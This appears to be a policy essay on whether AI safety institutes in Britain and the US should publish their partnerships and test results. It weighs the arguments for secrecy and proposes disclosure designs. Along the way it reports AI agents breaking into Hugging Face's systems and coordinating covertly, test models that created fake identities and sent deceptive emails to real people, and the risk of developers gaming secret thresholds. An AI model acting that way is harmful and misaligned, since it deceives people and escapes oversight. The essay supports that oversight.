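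The claim that publication would let people plan better is the weak point. Officials issued the June order under export-control powers seven weeks before the date on the framework, so publishing the framework on the day it was finished could not have warned Rothrock. The framework is also voluntary, so it may not limit what the Commerce Department does next time. Decisions about which models it covers rest partly on classified tests, and outsiders might still struggle to predict them after reading all seven pages.

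But even vague rules would be worth publishing. If Rothrock learned that officials had kept the power to shut down a model without notice, the backup systems would look like a sensible expense. If the framework promised customers notice, Legion could spend the money on something else. Bot Mutiny reported that the government withheld every record it found, so nobody has been able to find out which is closer to the truth.

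The benefit of publishing test results depends heavily on timing. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out four days before the model was due to be available for download, which gave security teams in any country a little time to prepare. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out at least a month after the model did. Businesses could still use it to choose between models, but attackers had already had access to GLM-5.2 for several weeks.

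### Public opinion and trust

Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans directly whether the government should publish its own test results. The closest question comes from Verasight, a polling company that surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, about ten days after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the halt in publication. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported requiring AI companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Verasight reported separately that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans supported the requirement.

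That is a large majority, but the question was about companies' results, not the government's. As Verasight summarises it, the question also mentioned no drawback, such as the risk of a detailed report helping an attacker, and people readily agree with a proposal that seems to have none.

Other polls show support for government testing or mandatory safety standards, which voters could favor without wanting test results published. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May, with a margin of error of four points. It found that 77% supported letting the federal government test advanced systems for national security risks before release, and 13% opposed it. The question described this as a plan President Trump was considering, which probably raised support. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI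 Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach.

Most people would not read the reports. Only 31% of respondents to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) had heard of DeepSeek, the subject of two of the centre's best-known publications. Fuller reporting would mainly inform journalists, researchers and businesses, and the rest of the public would get the information through them.

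Publication also does not reliably make people trust a government more. In experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues found that transparency had a muted and sometimes negative effect on trust (*The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, 2013). No comparable study of an AI safety institute seems to exist. When Britain's institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people during one of its tests, some readers may have admired its honesty, and others may have wondered what else could go wrong there. Both groups learned more about the institute, and if the incident justified a fall in trust, that fall would not mean disclosure had failed.

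## Arguments for confidentiality, tested

The White House has given few public reasons for its secrecy. According to Gizmodo, the June halt reportedly came from fear that people would misuse advanced models. The White House also said that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. Neither reason explains why the whole framework for reviewing new models is secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not tell whether officials were protecting national security, avoiding comment from outside researchers or doing something else. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked.

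Others have argued for confidentiality more fully. Their arguments cover different questions about disclosure, and a good reason to withhold a finding may not justify hiding the partnership that produced it.

### Dangerous information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Two of his types apply to test reports. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something people could already have known but a dangerous reader might have overlooked.

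1. A test report can contain details that help an attacker, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or can show which model is best at a kind of attack.
2. Some readers want to do harm and could not easily find this out for themselves.
3. The harm they could do outweighs what defenders and researchers would gain from the report.
4. Institutes should therefore withhold the information.

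Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that attackers could use the secret hacking benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 to evaluate or improve their own systems if the benchmarks were published. Thurnherr worries about results as well as methods, because a leaked result could steer hostile researchers towards work they would not otherwise have thought promising.

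AI-assisted attacks are a real threat. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. But the agency thought the attacks were only faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The attackers do not seem to have needed a government laboratory's help to choose a model, while defenders could have gained a good deal from early warning. The rise began three months after the American halt, so holding back reports did not prevent it, although more detailed reports might have made it worse.

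Developers already publish a lot about what their models can do. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, two OpenAI researchers explained how the company's AI agents had come to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to an account of the talk relayed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the agents struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, where they eventually shared partial exploits and divided up the work. An attacker would learn more from those details than from a table of benchmark scores. An institute adds little safety by withholding a general result that the developer has already announced, although OpenAI chose what to leave out of its talk and a government may hold details that no company would publish.

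The hazard also depends on whether anyone can fix the fault. A company can add a filter to a closed model after launch, but nobody can recall the copies of a downloadable one. On these grounds alone, officials should worry most about reports on downloadable models, yet the American centre has gone on publishing them. Officials could reply that attackers can test a downloadable model themselves, so a report tells them little. That is fair, and attackers cannot run the same tests on a closed model with its safeguards off, but they cannot normally use it in that state either.

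The argument is therefore very strong for withholding working attack methods and unfixed flaws, and fairly weak for withholding overall scores. It can also justify hiding who holds an unreleased model, if hackers might try to steal the model. It gives no general reason to hide the existence of an agreement between an institute and a developer, the agreement's ordinary terms, or the fact that a company delayed a launch because of a test.

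### Voluntary access

1. An institute without legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.
2. Developers will share less if the terms or results may become public.
3. An institute that sees less will miss dangers, and then it has less to publish anyway.
4. Institutes should therefore keep the terms and results confidential.

Thurnherr makes a version of this argument, warning that companies might withhold anything the law does not require them to share. An institute might not know what to ask for, since only the developer knows what it has built.

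The second premise can be partly checked, because governments have published parts of their arrangements and companies have had time to react. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still signed memoranda with Britain after it published its 2025 memorandum with Anthropic, and Google DeepMind, the last of the three to sign, made the firmest promise of access. In the United States, Anthropic kept working with the centre after the unflattering 2024 findings about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Three more developers joined the two companies as partners that month.

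So companies have tolerated publicity for broad promises and occasional awkward results. But without a published access agreement in either country, nobody has tested whether they would accept publicity for more sensitive terms, such as any right to edit a report.

The best evidence for the argument comes from the summer of 2026, when the UK institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that AI models had taken against real people and organisations during its tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. In September Anthropic, which had the most embarrassing results, launched its next Mythos model without giving the institute access first, as one would expect if the argument is right.

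But even if the institute had not disclosed the tests, Anthropic would have had good reason to pause them because its model had targeted real people. The White House's reported request to withhold new models from British testers, which it soon dropped, could also explain the pause. The episode is consistent with the argument but gives it little support.

Secrecy can also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor reported industry concern that firms outside the August briefing on the White House framework might not opt in to government review because they did not know enough about it. According to Nolan, even companies that work with downloadable models were unsure whether they could submit them. The companies at the briefing had commented on a draft, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document it presented, so they were essentially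 relying on memory.

American developers also have reasons to cooperate that do not depend on confidentiality. After the Commerce Department's export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline in June, a developer would probably hesitate to refuse a government test just because the centre might publish a summary. The British government has much less power over American companies, so the argument for confidentiality is stronger in Britain.

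Companies have a better case against the wide circulation of their data. Arithmetic supports Thurnherr's warning that more recipients mean more leaks. If each of *n* bodies has an independent chance *p* of leaking a file in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is 2% for one institute and about 18% for the ten founding members of the International Network. Real institutes are not equally secure, so the weakest member may account for most of the risk. The same arithmetic applies inside a single government, and Nolan reports that various American officials, rather than a single agency, will run the framework's reviews.

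This is a good reason to keep model weights, trade secrets and detailed unreleased results within a small group. It does not apply to the ordinary terms of an agreement, because those would be of little use to a competitor.

### Diplomacy

1. Foreign governments have information that an institute needs, and some will share it only in confidence.
2. Some would not cooperate at all if their voters or allies could see them doing it.
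3. If the institute publishes what such a partner told it, or names the partner, the cooperation will end.
4. Institutes should therefore keep foreign partners' information confidential, and sometimes the partnership too.

David Miliband, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended the first part of this argument in a court case about Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantanamo Bay. British judges had written seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told Britain about Mohamed's treatment, and Miliband asked them not to publish those paragraphs. He relied on the "control principle", under which a country does not release another's intelligence without its consent, and warned that the United States might share less if the judges published them.

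The Court of Appeal ordered publication in February 2010, largely because an American court had already published similar findings. Kenneth Clarke, then justice secretary, said in 2012 that the Americans had started disclosing less. He was then promoting a law to prevent such court orders, so his statement is not strong evidence, but the reaction he described is the one Miliband had predicted.

The case was about the contents of a confidential exchange between two countries that were already well known to share intelligence. In June 2010, four months after the ruling, their signals intelligence agencies published the text of the 1946 agreement behind much of that sharing. The agencies evidently saw no need to hide every agreement to protect what they exchange under it, although a 64-year-old text is easy to release.

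Australia and Canada made the same distinction in their AI memorandum, which they published even though it requires each side to protect the information it receives.

It is harder to test the claim that some governments would not want to be seen cooperating, because a successful secret partnership leaves no public trace. The public evidence offers little support for the claim. Members of the International Network announce their membership. Even the United States and China, which have more reason than most to be reluctant to be seen working together, announced that their presidents had discussed AI. A particular partner may still need anonymity, for instance if its government faces an election or a threat from a neighbour. That would justify hiding that one partnership for a time, and the officials who hid it should be able to say what the danger was.

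Secrecy can also harm diplomacy. In August 2026 Axios reported that American allies outside the framework process would have to guess how the administration planned to carry out one of its main AI policies. The European Union declined to comment to Axios and Britain did not respond to several requests, perhaps out of discretion or perhaps because they did not know the plan.

The argument therefore covers what a foreign partner supplied in confidence, which may include findings and some details of the work. It seldom covers the partnership's existence or general terms.

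### Test integrity

1. A score measures a model's ability only if the model has not already learned the answers.
2. If an institute publishes its test questions, developers will end up training models on them, by accident or on purpose.
3. New tests are slow and expensive to write.
4. Institutes should therefore keep their tests private.

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can recall an answer without being able to work it out, and its score then overstates its ability. Researchers call this contamination. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023), Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues urged researchers to encrypt any test data they release. They also advised against testing a closed model unless its owner lets users exclude their data from training.

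*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) measured the effect by giving models a written description of a software fault and asking which file contained it, without showing them any files. Models named the right file in up to 76% of tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a public test that the American centre has also used, but in at most 53% of tasks from software projects outside the benchmark. Memory probably explains much of the difference, although models might have learned about the benchmark's well-known projects anyway. The WeirdML team suspected the same problem when it compared public and private tests.

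This argument is good but limited, because hiding questions from the public protects a test only if developers cannot see them either. When an institute tests a closed model on the developer's computers, it has to send its questions there and then depends on the developer's promise not to keep the questions.

The government's review covers a model only if it reaches a classified threshold on hacking tests. A developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score slightly below it. That is a reason to keep the threshold secret from developers, but officials may share it with them, as Axios noted. The companies with the most to gain from gaming the test may therefore learn more about it than the public does. Developers have less reason to game the test while the review remains voluntary, since they can decline it.

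Keeping tests private also hinders scientific scrutiny. Brand and Lambert could not check whether PortBench, the centre's private software test, was fair, and outsiders are even less able to judge a classified benchmark. Outside scrutiny matters because the people who wrote a test may be the last to notice that its questions are poor.

An institute can keep its test questions secret and still publish the results, much as the centre did with PortBench when it gave the scores and described the kind of task. The argument justifies withholding only the questions, the answers and perhaps the thresholds, which are a small part of what the partners did. It is no reason to conceal a partnership's existence, its terms or any decision that followed a test.

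### Candour and cost

1. Officials give better advice if they can be blunt about a company or a minister without expecting to read their words in a newspaper.
2. Staff who prepare reports for the public have less time to test models.
3. In a small institute, these losses outweigh what the public gains.
4. Institutes should therefore keep advice private and publish sparingly.

Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's Freedom of Information Act, became the best-known advocate of the first premise. In his memoir *A Journey* (2010), he called himself a "nincompoop" for introducing the law and argued that governments need a reasonable level of confidentiality to debate and make decisions properly.

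There is little evidence of a general loss of candour. Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010), in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK*, interviewed officials and found little sign that the Act had made them record less or advise less frankly. In 2012 the House of Commons Justice Committee could not conclude with any certainty that the Act had had this effect. The effect is hard to measure because an official who decides not to write something down leaves no record for researchers to count.

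For example, the UK institute's directors sent the Prime Minister a letter in November 2026 that soon became public. The letter was not bland, though the directors may have put sharper remarks about particular companies elsewhere.

Candour is a decent reason to withhold advice while officials are still making up their minds. It is much weaker once they have decided, because the public can learn the decision and the main reasons for it without reading every email. It should not normally justify hiding the existence of a partnership, but officials seem to have used it that way in May 2026, when the centre's announcement of three new agreements disappeared. Axios' *AI+ Government* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the centre had been told to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its AI order. Officials may reasonably want to settle a policy before they explain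 it, but the centre had already made and announced these agreements, so removing the page did not protect any unfinished advice.

Keeping a draft secret can also hide mistakes while they are still easy to correct. Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the finished framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models caused before release. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems weeks earlier. Readers of a public draft would probably have noticed the gap.

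A more practical argument is cost. Thurnherr notes that institutes need time and money to gather information, decide what is safe to share and share it. If turning an internal evaluation into a public report takes one person a month, reporting on all 40 evaluations that the American centre had completed by May 2026 would have taken more than three years of one person's work, or about a twentieth of what a staff of 60 does in a year. A body with $10 million a year could afford that, but the expense is not trivial. The people who can write such reports are also often the ones who can run the tests, so reporting could take time away from testing.

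Cost is therefore a fair reason to publish fewer long reports, but not to withhold existing documents such as a signed memorandum, which somebody would only have to check and post. Withholding the seven-page White House framework has probably taken more government staff time than posting it would have.

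## Ways to disclose part of a partnership

A government can accept the good arguments for confidentiality and still publish much about a partnership. It can do so in several ways, which reveal different information.

| Design | What the public learns | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of partnerships | That a partnership exists, and its terms | The institute or its parent department |
| Register of tests | What the partners did | The institute, with an auditor holding sealed entries |
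| Summary with details removed | What they did and found, in outline | The institute, after the company checks for trade secrets |
| Pooled results | What they found across several models, but not about any one | The institute or a group of institutes |
| Release after a fixed delay | What they did and found, and perhaps what the company changed, some months late | The institute |
| Review by cleared outsiders | Whether someone independent has checked the secret parts | Legislators, auditors or an inspector general |

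### A register of partnerships

A partnership register is a public list of an institute's agreements. Each entry gives the partner, purpose, dates, funding, legal form and publication terms (who may read, edit or delay a report). The institute already has this information, so the register would take little work to produce.

American law requires something similar for some foreign agreements. Under the Case-Zablocki Act, which Congress widened in 2022, the State Department must send Congress the text of certain non-binding agreements with foreign governments and normally publish it within 120 days. An agreement qualifies if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. A memorandum on testing methods might qualify only through such a request. The Act does not cover an agency's memoranda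 with American companies.

The partnership between Google DeepMind and the UK institute is a useful test case because the partners have published more about it than most partners do about theirs. The entry below draws on the government's broad memorandum with the company, the two announcements of the separate research memorandum, one of them by Isaac and Larter, and Google's launch post *A New Era of Intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025).

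| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Partner | Google DeepMind |
| Purpose | Testing the company's most capable models; joint safety and security research |
| Start | Testing: November 2023. Research memorandum: announced 11 December 2025 |
| End | Broad memorandum: about December 2028. Research memorandum: **not stated** |
| Legal form | Two memoranda of understanding. Agreement behind the testing since 2023: **not stated** |
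| Money | Broad memorandum: no financial commitments. Research memorandum: **not stated** |
| What the company shares | Data and ideas; also proprietary models, according to the company only |
| Access before release | Yes for Gemini 3, according to the company. As a general term: **not stated** |
| Publication terms | Joint reports planned. Who may edit or delay them: **not stated** |
| Joint work so far | Includes a paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, with other developers |
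| Full list of models tested | **Not stated** |

"Not stated" means only that the announcements and the published memorandum do not give the answer. Most of the blanks are ordinary terms, such as an end date or a rule about editing. Those two would not help an attacker, and someone at the institute could probably fill them in in an afternoon. A register should have a separate entry for each agreement. Otherwise, a reader could easily assume that the published memorandum governs the testing.

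The worst weakness of a register is that readers cannot tell when an entry is missing. To find omissions, an auditor could compare the list with the institute's files once a year. Entries also go out of date, as the federal record of the Carnegie Mellon award did, and partners who dislike publicity might switch to unwritten agreements. If a foreign partner needs anonymity, the register could list the partnership without the partner's name and give a date for reconsidering the omission.

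### Registering tests before the results are known

A list of agreements doesn't show which tests an institute ran or how many of the results it withheld. Medicine had this problem with clinical trials, because a company could publish the trials that were favorable to its drug and withhold the others. Since 2005, leading medical journals have normally refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law also requires many sponsors to register their trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and post results there, usually within a year of collecting the main data. Each entry records what the researchers plan to measure, which makes it harder for them to switch to a more favorable measure afterwards.

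Registration may have had a large effect on trial results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering their trials in advance. Registration may not explain all of the fall, since newer treatments often have to beat better existing ones.

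Sponsors comply much less consistently with the duty to post results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and had posted results either on time or late for 64%. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not yet imposed one.

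An AI safety institute could register each test at the start, listing the model, the method and a planned publication date. If the American centre had done this, readers could see which of its 40 or so evaluations never led to a public report.

Trial registration in medicine is only a partial model for AI testing. A developer often wants to hide the existence of an unreleased model, so an institute might have to leave a sealed, dated entry with an auditor, who would open it on launch day. Registration also suits fixed benchmarks better than attempts to break a model's safeguards, in which testers change their plans as they learn. Drug companies put up with registration because they need the journals and the regulator, but an AI developer doesn't need a voluntary test in the same way and can decline it.

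### Summaries and pooled results

A summary report names the model, describes the kind of test and gives the main result, but leaves out prompts, unfixed flaws and trade secrets. Thurnherr thought that the level of detail mattered when institutes share results after a launch, and that institutes might even be able to share less detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. However, whoever removes the sensitive details can also remove embarrassing ones.

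It helps if readers know who had the chance to edit a published assessment. In September 2026 METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, published a summary of its assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and ten working days of access to the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. A note at the top of the summary explains this and adds that the agreement was unpaid. Readers therefore know that Anthropic could edit the summary, though they can't see what it changed. They can also see that Anthropic gave a private group access before release to a model it withheld from the British government's testers.

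Pooling lets an institute publish the details of each test without identifying the models. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* partly takes this approach. Similarly, the California law SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, combined information about critical AI safety incidents every year from 2027.

Publishing only an average can hide the result that matters most. Suppose an institute tests five models, and four of them refuse 95% of requests for help with a weapon while the fifth refuses 40%. The average is 84%, which gives little hint of how bad the fifth model is. The institute could also publish the lowest score, but people would try to guess whose it was. With so few leading developers, they might guess correctly, especially if the other companies published their own scores.

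A group report can name the companies involved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a single assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Being examined together may have made it easier for them to agree. METR also told readers that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

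### Release after a fixed delay

Some information is dangerous only for a while. People who find software flaws have long handled such information through coordinated disclosure, telling the software's maker privately and publishing after a fixed period. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install it. In July 2025 the team also began announcing each flaw publicly within about a week of reporting it to the maker. The announcement names the maker, the product and the date the deadline expires, but doesn't explain how to exploit the flaw.

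Software makers mostly meet the deadline or come close. *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reports that makers had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Google's Project Zero team reported under its 90-day policy from 2019 to 2021. But a rigid deadline can do harm. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google added a short grace period the following month.

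An institute could likewise promise to publish its results 90 days after a model's launch. That delay would suit results on hacking ability. In July 2026, the British institute estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, defenders would read the results at least a month before attackers could download a comparable model. US law allows five years of protection for joint research under a CRADA, which would be far too long for this purpose.

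Project Zero can insist on its deadline because it usually finds flaws without the maker's help. An institute that published against a developer's wishes might not get access to the next model, so it would need to agree on the delay with the developer before testing, preferably on the same terms for every company. Delaying publication also helps less when nobody can fix the problem, as with a model people have already downloaded.

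A deadline that starts at launch never takes effect if a company abandons the model because of what the institute found. The public then never hears about what may have been the institute's most useful test. A second deadline, perhaps a year after the test, would close this gap.

### Review by people who can see everything

Officials will keep some findings secret for years, but they can let outsiders with security clearance read them. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, examines secret material and uses asterisks in its public reports to show where the government has cut text. Parliament set up the committee in its present form ten years before the AI institute existed, so the government would probably have to extend the committee's remit to cover the institute. The Prime Minister also has to clear the committee's reports, which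 can delay publication. The committee sent its report on Russia to Downing Street in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election.

The US Commerce Department's inspector general has a legal right to the department's records and could detect softened findings by comparing the testing centre's drafts with its final reports. But President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge who later ruled the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them. An inspector general who can be removed that easily may hesitate to embarrass the White House.

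The public has to trust a cleared reviewer's account of the secret material. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how reliable such an account can be. They concern a company rather than a government institute, but the public depends on the reviewer in the same way.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is public only in redacted form. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

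They also told the public how the withheld material had affected their judgement. It did not change their overall verdict, but examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The terms of the review were also public, and they allowed Anthropic to veto it or remove any part. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The review was fairly light, based entirely on the company's own report.

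METR had been reading Anthropic's unredacted reports for a year by then, starting no later than METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had already found mistakes. In May 2026 METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It published its original review beside an updated one and explained the differences.

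On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would expand METR's access, giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team, as reported in Japanese by 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, but it could still redact confidential information and soon did so on a large scale. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping rival developers. This is probably the case that Liam Byrne raised with the Prime Minister later that month.

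Even then, METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it was and was not free to discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A committee could question Anthropic about this specific disagreement without seeing the redacted pages.

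Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish more than their conclusions. Outsiders generally have to trust that an evaluator such as METR isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions that have no settled methods. If evaluators published only conclusions, companies could pick friendly evaluators and nobody could tell. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Cotra worked on, described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

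Cotra is right about evidence that is safe to publish. For classified results, a statement like METR's may be the most the public can get, and it is much better than silence. A government could let an inspector general or a committee disclose that information was withheld, who withheld it, and whether it changed the verdict. METR got the right to disclose these things by agreement with a company. A reviewer of classified tests would probably need that right to be set in law, because the government under review also decides what is classified.

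### Bills and official proposals

Neither Britain nor the United States appears to have a law that specifically requires its institute to publish partnership agreements or test results. No bill before either legislature seems to require this either, though several proposals address related topics.

The most direct attempt in Congress is still Budd's letter of June 2026, which has no legal force. Budd noted that President Trump's order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. He sent the director a copy of the letter. A bill based on the letter would have to settle whether the NSA could overrule the testing centre on publication. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which was still a bill when Transformer described it in July, would not give the centre's staff a right to publish.

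Other proposals deal mainly with companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The draft is a variation on an earlier proposal called the Frontier Act, and the dispute over it is mostly about how much state law it would override and how hard it would be for the government to block a dangerous model. Neither the draft nor the Frontier Act seems to have become law by early December 2026.

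Peter Kyle said in November 2024 that planned legislation would turn Britain's institute into an arm's-length body, a public body with some independence from ministers. Such bodies normally publish their own annual report and accounts, which would at least have separated the institute's spending from its department's. That legislation does not appear to have passed, and in July 2026 the government moved the institute into the Cabinet Office instead.
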